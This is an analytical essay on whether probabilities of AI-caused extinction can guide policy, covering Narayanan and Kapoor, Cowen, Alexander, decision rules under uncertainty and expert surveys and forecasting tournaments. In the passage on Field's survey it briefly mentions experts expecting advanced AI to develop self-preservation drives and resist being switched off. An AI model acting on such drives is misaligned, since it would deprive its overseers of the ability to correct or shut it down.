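Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from what a government owes the people it restricts. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race needn't give reasons, because anyone can ignore the odds. But a government that stopped companies from releasing AI models openly would impose costs on people who may not believe in the danger, so it should be able to tell them where its probability came from. The argument goes roughly like this:

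- A government should limit people's freedom only for reasons that it can justify to them.
- Past cases can't justify a probability of extinction by AI, because none is similar enough.
- Nobody has a theory from which to calculate the probability.
- Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess.
- A good track record can't vouch for the guess, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting events this rare and unusual.
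- So governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

The claim about past cases is the reference class problem again, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which drivers it compares them with, and insurers can tolerate that. Even Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done, could be compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

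A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the calculations don't address loss of control.

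Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind academics forecasting extinction, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also say they largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to these particular estimates because they find them unreliable, though in principle the estimates could become more reliable. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still choose a career because of a 10% credence in AI catastrophe, much as Matloff would allow.

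The premise about freedom is hard to meet, since reasonable people can reject most judgements about unprecedented dangers. Britain's rearmament in the 1930s might not have met it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the government had reasons it could explain, such as what Germany was doing. But then a government might also justify restrictions on AI by explaining its reasons, without relying on a number.

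### Guesses that differ by a factor of 100

Narayanan and Kapoor point to how widely the guesses vary. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the most skilled forecasters put it at 0.12% or less.

The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than who is asked. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey of 912 college graduates whose median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, researchers first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The lightning example may have lowered these answers, but asking for a percentage may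 also have raised the earlier ones, since people rarely use percentages below 1.

People can also exaggerate a danger by trying to be humble. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and therefore gives the eruption a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Splitting an event into steps can cause the opposite mistake. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver probably hadn't accounted for a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages being more likely to survive the later ones. Carlsmith's six-step estimate avoids this mistake only if each step's probability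 properly takes the earlier steps into account.

People who hear these probabilities can also misreport or misinterpret them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim, but then restates it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Hubinger had written "within the next decade". Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% probability of doom as techno-optimistic. They would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

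### Is exaggerating small risks undetectable?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a rare event, because the record can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G states 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of a better overall score. Their answer is on the order of a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With the Brier score, it is on the order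 of a trillion. They call this kind of exaggeration of small probabilities "simply empirically undetectable".

The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. If G's floor is ε = 0.01, F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is only about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event. Luck matters far more, because each forecaster's score has a variance of about 0.25 per event. For F to be ahead 95% of the time, F's advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages. The number of forecasts each of them needs is therefore

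N = 1.645² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion.

For the Brier score, the advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about 0.039, which gives about 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates leave out constant factors, so on their own assumptions the problem is worse than they say.

But we can ask F and G the same questions, as forecasting tournaments do. Their scores are then identical on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and most of the luck cancels out. F now needs only about 140,000 forecasts with the logarithmic score and 100,000 with the Brier score. Of 140,000 events, about 1,400 have a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that about 14 of those will happen, but on average only 7 do. The other 138,600 events don't help us judge who is better, so if we ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,400 questions are enough with the logarithmic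 score and 1,000 with the Brier score.

G's mistake is also mild, since the events below 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, but that mistake is easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events. If the 1% forecasts are right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true probabilities are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, which will be evidence that the forecasts were too high.

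A forecasting site could therefore detect whether people exaggerate small risks by asking each forecaster about a thousand questions on unlikely events that will be settled within a year. This would be a lot of work, and related events would provide less information than independent ones. The test still couldn't show that skill at judging these risks carries over to extinction by AI, so the argument about track records depends mainly on the lack of comparable cases and only slightly on the mathematics of rare events.

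Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules lead forecasters to give high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster should pick a number near the top of their range. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. The best number to report is the average, about 5%. That looks close to the top of the range, but it isn't exaggerated, because if the two chances are equally likely, a catastrophe happens about 5% of the time.

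The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the related argument that no outcome could show a 30% probability of doom to be wrong. It contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the mistake. But a single outcome would still be some evidence about whose probability was better. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, someone who said 1% will have given that outcome about ten times the probability that someone who said 90% gave it. The main problem is that this evidence will come too late to help anyone decide what to do.

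### Does declining to estimate favour a policy?

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" only make those claims harder to compare. In the manager's example, one person gives extinction by AI a one-in-a-million chance and another gives it 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the US power grid for a day, while the second thinks the chance is 80%. If it happens, the first person should change their mind much more than the second.

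In the example, the first person's credence rises to one in a thousand, which is more than the axioms allow. A present credence must equal the average of the expected later ones, so someone who starts at one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance can rise to at most one in 10,000 if the attack happens. The mistake supports the reply, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had said "negligible" and "serious" instead of using numbers.

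The reply also notes that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that numbers can help with an unusual event when news arrives every day, but weaker evidence that they can help when years of news fit rival theories equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a track record on them.

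Several readers objected that if the risk is uncertain, it could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This objection is strong because a costly pause in AI development can't be worthwhile if the danger is negligible, so their condition rules out a pause regardless of how large the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about probabilities.

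Their defence is that only people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their estimates. This is a reasonable political principle that many liberals would share. But the unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, and someone who cares less about the freedom to develop AI, or more about the safety of people who never agreed to the risk, could put it on the developers.

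Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. If we were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. With AI it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean, because companies already try to make their products controllable. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but it would be better to state two of them, such as 10% if safety spending stays as it is and 8% if it doubles. Both would be guesses, but the difference between them would be an estimate of how much the extra spending reduces the risk.

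Narayanan and Kapoor took much the same position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that they hadn't tried to quantify probabilities but were describing what they saw as the median outcome. This still involves some probabilistic thinking, because a median outcome has about as much probability on one side as on the other. They recommended reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), this includes research on risks further downstream, better monitoring, and measures that help however AI develops.

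### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, thinks nobody today can predict even the medium-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and an absence of radical technological change, and Cowen argues that AI is about to bring such change. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction.

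Cowen distrusts long arguments for doom because it is easier to describe how things could go wrong than how they could go well. In his view, the longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become and the more they believe they can predict the future. He still supports work on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

Cowen then asks whether we should board a plane if we have no idea whether it can land. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the stable period is ending anyway, and that the question is whether we get something in return. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", because AI could make intelligence widely available and help with other existential risks, and because China may take the lead if America waits.

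Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023); "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and considered three, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen means that very few things have threatened to kill everyone, so we should start from a low rate and keep to it until someone gives a strong argument for changing it. But we have no rate to start from for alien starships, and for AI, the reference classes discussed earlier give opposite rates. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began killed everyone, which suggests 0%. About a dozen times, a more intelligent human species succeeded another, and by Alexander's account the earlier one always died out,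 which suggests 100%.

Or perhaps there are a hundred possible futures and extinction is one of them, so its chance is 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and we could make the danger look as small as we liked by adding harmless stories. We could also make the danger look larger by listing more ways for AI to cause extinction. If there were 50 independent ways, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happened would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

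The last possibility is that we should treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% and asked Cowen for a number. He also repeated the claim that total uncertainty means 50%, which fails for the reasons given earlier, but the rest of his reply doesn't depend on that claim. His reply works against anyone who infers "don't worry" directly from "we can't know".

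Cowen's point about the end of stability suggests a better reading, which Alexander doesn't consider. On this reading, Cowen argues that the world without rapid AI progress is also unpredictable, with wars, pandemics and rival powers, so the unknowns on each side give us no reason to prefer either. He concludes that we should decide based on what we can judge, such as AI's near-term benefits and the fact that earlier technologies turned out well on the whole. Read this way, Cowen never claims that AI will be safe. In a May 2023 EconTalk interview, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he added that people who fear AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

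This version isn't a fallacy, but it needs premises that don't follow from agnosticism. It assumes that the unknown dangers of rapid progress are no worse than those of slower progress. It also treats the printing press and fire as a guide to AI, an odd choice of reference class for someone who thinks nobody can see where AI is going. Even if stability is ending, there are many speeds between stopping AI development and going as fast as possible.

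### What uncertainty recommends

Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance in his May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*. He accepts that the probabilities are uncertain in Knight's sense, and says this is a reason to spend more on prevention, because nobody can learn from the mistake after extinction.

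Leigh writes the welfare of society as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt,

where u(cₜ) is how well off people are at time t, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers u(cₜ) for a few years. Extinction makes every later term zero.

Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who found that spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be worthwhile even if only people alive today count. The reasoning starts from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. Suppose someone earning $50,000 a year would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Spending 1% of their income, or $500, is then worthwhile if it lowers their risk of death by at least 1 in 20,000. They can work this out without deciding whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 30%.

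They do have to believe that the money lowers the risk by that much and doesn't raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would raise it. Cowen thinks AI could help prevent other disasters, and the risk of those may be considerable. Leigh quotes Ord's estimates of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century and about 1 in 10 from AI, which leaves roughly 7% from other causes. Delaying AI could make some of those other catastrophes more likely, and they would be just as permanent. Leigh's point about irreversibility is a good reason to care more about extinction than about an equally likely recession. But the case for caution depends on irreversibility and a belief that precautions work, not on the uncertainty itself.

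The same is true for people who use ranges of probability. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay critical of precise credences, discusses a rule called maximality, which rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the person's range. When someone's beliefs are very vague, the rule permits a very wide variety of actions. If they think a pause in AI development could lower or raise the risk of extinction by five percentage points, the rule lets them support or oppose the pause.

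A stricter rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule compares worst expected values. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin's appeal with two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities should take the second.

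A legal scholar who has examined maximin as a rule for regulators thinks it makes sense under three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: people can't assign probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could end in something they can hardly accept. AI may meet the first and third conditions, but avoiding its worst case could mean giving up enormous gains in health and wealth. Applying the rule to every hazard would also be ruinous, because a society that spent heavily to remove a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left for ordinary dangers with a 90% chance of happening.

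The scholar therefore suggests comparing how much worse one option's worst case is with how much people would give up to avoid it. When a catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be unwise, strong precautions are reasonable, including against AI. But if two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, the scholar would choose that one.

This approach doesn't need precise probabilities, but it does need some judgement of likelihood. Gardiner would apply maximin only to realistic threats, because otherwise we would have to guard against every catastrophe anyone can imagine. People who accept maximin will therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI if they disagree about whether extinction is a realistic threat.

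*Not Even Wrong* lists other ways for institutions to act without a number. They can fund several approaches at once, try cheap and reversible measures first, and decide in advance what level of observed harm would make them do more. Governments already pay for pandemic preparation without agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic. These methods are sensible, but they don't determine how much to spend.

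### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Under Knightian uncertainty, people often know what could happen but not how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI poses a harder problem because nobody can list everything that could go wrong. Regulators approving a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. AI could cause harms that nobody has imagined yet, and Carpenter and colleagues think probability loses much of its meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete.

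That seems too strong for the running example. "A catastrophe by 2100" and "no catastrophe by 2100" cover every possible outcome, including catastrophes by routes nobody has thought of. A person can assign catastrophe a probability of 10% and reserve part of that for the unknown routes. But the incomplete list is a serious problem for justifying the 10%, because nobody can study a route they haven't imagined.

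Carpenter and colleagues propose adding to the list. One team would write detailed stories of possible disasters, insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and costly each one is, and decision-makers would combine the results. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta under specified wind conditions.

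They use a standard insurance model in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from each disaster:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and each Z is the cost of one of them. Suppose AI accidents of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $1 billion each. Anyone who looks only at past losses will expect $2 billion a year. If the writers then describe a $1 trillion disaster and the underwriters give it a 1-in-200 chance each year, the expected loss rises by $5 billion to $7 billion.

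Writing more stories could make people more afraid, as Cowen warns. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the writers, so that the underwriters can give an implausible story a very low probability. They also ask for stories with enough detail about causes and possible countermeasures for the underwriters to judge. This could correct too much fear as well as too little. But the 1 in 200 is still an estimate in Knight's sense, and underwriters have no claims data on AI disasters to check it against. The method shows which scenarios an estimate covers, but it can't show how much probability belongs to the scenarios nobody has written.

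### Allowing for flaws in the model

People can also disagree about a number because they allow differently for what they might have missed. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) distinguishes between reporting what your own model of the world implies and first adjusting for flaws and gaps the model may have. Someone who can't imagine humans ever cooperating with aliens might put the chance near zero without adjusting, and at 10% or 30% after adjusting. Ngo prefers to adjust when the question is about the distant future, because people often lack the right concepts. Someone asked in 1823 whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would have compared it with the sciences they knew, and would never have thought of computer science.

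A speaker and a listener who follow different customs can misunderstand each other. The speaker says "90%", meaning that they see almost no way for humanity to survive advanced AI. The listener thinks nobody could predict the future that well, and the two end up arguing about prediction instead of AI. Ngo says this often happened in his debate with Yudkowsky. He suggests that speakers describe their models instead, for example by saying "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive". He also suggests that anyone who gives a number should say how much it allows for the model being wrong.

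We can write the adjustment as

credence = trust × model's answer + (1 − trust) × fallback,

where trust is the probability that the model is sound, and the fallback is what the person would believe without it. Someone whose model says 90%, who trusts it 60% and whose fallback is 5% should have a credence of 0.54 + 0.02, or 56%.

Commenters pointed out that doubt about a model needn't make a person much more optimistic. If the same person's fallback were 50%, their credence would be 74%. One commenter said that the difficulty of predicting AI development made them more worried, because it is hard to make something safe without knowing when it will become dangerous. Another doubted that better wording would settle much, because Cowen and Yudkowsky really disagree about how to reason about a new technology. A third suggested that people name the conditions under which their model would fail,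 such as AI being unable to speed up AI research. Ngo replied that the deepest doubts are about whether such concepts will even be relevant, and that these doubts are harder to list.

Nate Soares, who has long worked with Yudkowsky on AI safety, rejects the idea that this kind of uncertainty needs rules of its own. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares criticises the maxmin rule with a game. You face one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B:

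| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 | win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 | win $10 |

Drawer A is worth $3 on average in the first box and $5 in the second. Drawer B is worth $2 in the first and $10 in the second. If value is measured in dollars, maxmin compares each drawer's worse average, $3 and $2, and picks drawer A, which loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. The rule applies caution only to the question of which box you face. Soares thinks people should instead express caution in how much they value each outcome. Someone who would suffer badly from losing $1,000 should count that loss as worse than the dollar figure suggests, and will then choose drawer B by the ordinary rule.

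A defender of maxmin could count the loss the same way and would also choose drawer B, so the game mainly shows that maxmin doesn't protect people from bad luck in general. Soares's deeper objection is that uncertainty is in people's heads, whether it comes from a fair die or from a gap in their knowledge. He thinks people should expect surprises, be ready to revise their credences and look for more information, but act on the credences they have.

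Ngo's proposal is compatible with this, because Ngo also puts a number on the possible flaws. The person in the example would act on 56% either way. But a listener who heard only "56%" wouldn't know how much of it came from the model. Given all three figures, a listener who shared the 5% fallback but trusted the model only 20% could calculate their own credence as 0.18 + 0.04, or 22%.

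## Whether training explains who states numbers

A machine learning researcher and a LessWrong reader may both expect companies to build systems more capable than people and doubt that anyone will know how to control them. If training in probability is one cause of the disagreement over catastrophe probabilities, the LessWrong reader should still be more willing to say "10% by 2100", and the researcher should more often reply that nobody has the data for a number. An economist who follows Knight should also decline to give a number, although one who learned Savage's theory has no reason to decline.

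People can decline to give a probability in different ways. Someone who believes one-off events have no probabilities should leave the question blank even in an anonymous survey, while someone who has only learned that careful scientists don't publish figures without data might fill in the survey but never mention a number in public. So we need to know how many people skip the question when asked and who brings up a number unprompted. The size of the number is a separate matter, since a person can think in credences and put the danger at 0.01%.

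### Machine learning researchers answer when asked

The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but has published results only through 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The team tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, found 18,459 working email addresses, and got 2,778 responses (15%). They promised anonymity, offered $50, and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract mainly people who worry about AI.

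Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 2,637 answers come from 95% of the respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in the survey answered it. The question they skipped most, which 90% answered, was about when AI could take over the job of AI researcher. So respondents didn't treat the extinction question as unanswerable. Grace and colleagues deleted written replies that they couldn't turn into a number, so anyone who typed an objection is among the missing 5%.

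This is strong evidence against the idea that machine learning training makes people refuse to state probabilities. The survey had no comparison group of rationalists, but even if every LessWrong reader would answer, the gap among people willing to take such a survey would be only about five percentage points. Vaden Masrani, who objects to treating made-up numbers as evidence, is among the participants Grace and colleagues thank by name, but we don't know whether he answered the extinction question.

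The main weakness is the 85% who didn't respond. AI Impacts has a good reply to the concern that worried researchers inflated the results, which is that people who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought also had a median of 5%. But this reply doesn't cover people who dislike forecasting. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which could put them off even without a mention of extinction. If 30% of the researchers reject such probabilities and are ten times less likely than the others to take part, they would make up only 0.3 / (0.3 + 7), or about 4%, of the respondents, and almost everyone who took part would still give a number. A tenfold difference seems too large for such a vague invitation, but nobody has measured it. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why, but only 12 used it.

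Giving a number in a survey also doesn't mean that a person had one beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned people to estimate either the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, or the probability that an inability to control AI would. The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet people who saw the second question gave higher answers on average, 19.4% against 16.2%. With samples this large, a gap of that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had a similar gap. Perhaps the words "inability to control" made a disaster easier to imagine.

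Respondents' answers about dates were just as unstable. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Many respondents may have invented a figure because there was a box to fill in. The college graduates whose answers fell so far when researchers asked for odds seem to have done the same. People can fill in the box and still think the figure is worth very little.

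### Disagreement about AI itself

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether differences in what experts believe and know about AI explain their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale and reported how well they knew several technical terms, but they didn't give probabilities.

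One cluster of respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and thought that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first cluster also tended to know less about safety research. For example, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well.

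Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from rejecting its premises, but the evidence is modest. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) correlated at 0.23 with denying that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents one of four short texts at random, their opinions hardly changed.

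Even so, the survey shows how much people can disagree about AI before anyone mentions probability. It also found that 77% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and a person can agree with that without having a number in mind. One respondent did raise something like the machine learning objection, complaining that an essay extrapolated naively from a graph and that past trends can't predict the future. Other written comments were about AI itself, such as that today's language models have no motives or that companies misusing AI are the real danger.

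### When everybody gives a number

Everyone in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had agreed to give probabilities, which removed the disagreement over whether to give them. The 169 participants were experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them in writing and discussed them in teams. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

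Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report these medians for the end of 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 3% | 0.38% |

People who all accepted numerical credences still gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of eight. Superforecasters probably state credences more often than any other group, and they gave the lower figure, so practice with credences doesn't by itself lead people to high estimates.

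Discussion did little to close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since the right answer wouldn't emerge soon enough to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The format may also have been at fault. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the arguments. Also, even ideal Bayesians needn't converge if they interpret the arguments differently.

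The experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about what advanced AI would do. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human workers or would transform the economy just as much. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the later questions.) The assumption narrowed the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of six, but it should have closed the gap if the two groups had differed only over whether such AI would arrive.

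Superforecasters may have given low figures partly because they expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the 38 questions that had since resolved, and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters the most. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' opinion of AI, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% forecast of extinction is nearer the truth, because that forecast also depends on what AI does once it is capable enough.

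Self-selection is a serious problem here, because an expert who thought these probabilities were meaningless is unlikely to have signed up for months of producing them. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement overlaps with the rationalist community. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

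### Economists who forecast and economists who calculate

Economists also give numbers when asked. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 leading economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public. They found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected different rates of AI progress. The tournament's participants disagreed about extinction in much the same way.

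The survey was about the economy, but economists have also joined a panel that makes forecasts about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 60 of the 277 experts were economists. A survey of the same panel in May and June 2026 asked about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute reports a single median for all the experts, so we can't compare economists with computer scientists. But a person's view of how fast AI is improving could evidently change their answer fivefold, even if their theory of probability stayed the same.

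Panels asked about other outcomes have also readily given numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than extinction.

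Some economists calculate with extinction probabilities without claiming to know them. Charles Jones, whose work on spending to reduce AI risk came up earlier, published a model in 2024 in which society uses AI for T years and then stops. During those years consumption grows by 10% a year, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. In one version, people value consumption by its logarithm, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start. It is worth more as they get richer. Using AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth exceeds the expected loss from extinction:

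0.10 > 0.01 × (6 + 0.10 × T).

The two sides are equal when T is 40. By then people are about 55 times richer, if they are still alive, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the risk is 2% a year, the right-hand side starts at 0.12, so society should never use AI. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that people value consumption c at −1/c plus a constant, they should stop using AI after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

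Jones can do all this without believing that the risk is 1% a year, because that figure is only an assumption in the calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly takes rough scenarios from what well-known experts have said, without predicting which is right, and calls estimating the probability of doom "a daunting task". An economist can therefore apply Savage's mathematics to AI extinction and still agree with Knight that nobody knows the odds.

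### Who volunteers a number

Several machine learning researchers have published estimates without being surveyed. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Sceptics also give estimates. Field cites the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, that the probability is effectively zero.

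Working in AI safety, where many people have picked up the rationalist habit of stating credences, may explain why Hubinger gives a number, but it is a poor explanation for LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who both made their names in ordinary machine learning. Some people with a thorough rationalist education are also reluctant to give numbers. In 2008 Yudkowsky advised against inventing them, though *The Economics of p(doom)* now lists him at almost 100%. Ngo would often rather describe a model of the future than state a percentage. So training in subjective Bayesianism is neither necessary nor sufficient for giving a number. It could still make people more likely to give one, but we can't tell how much from a few famous cases.

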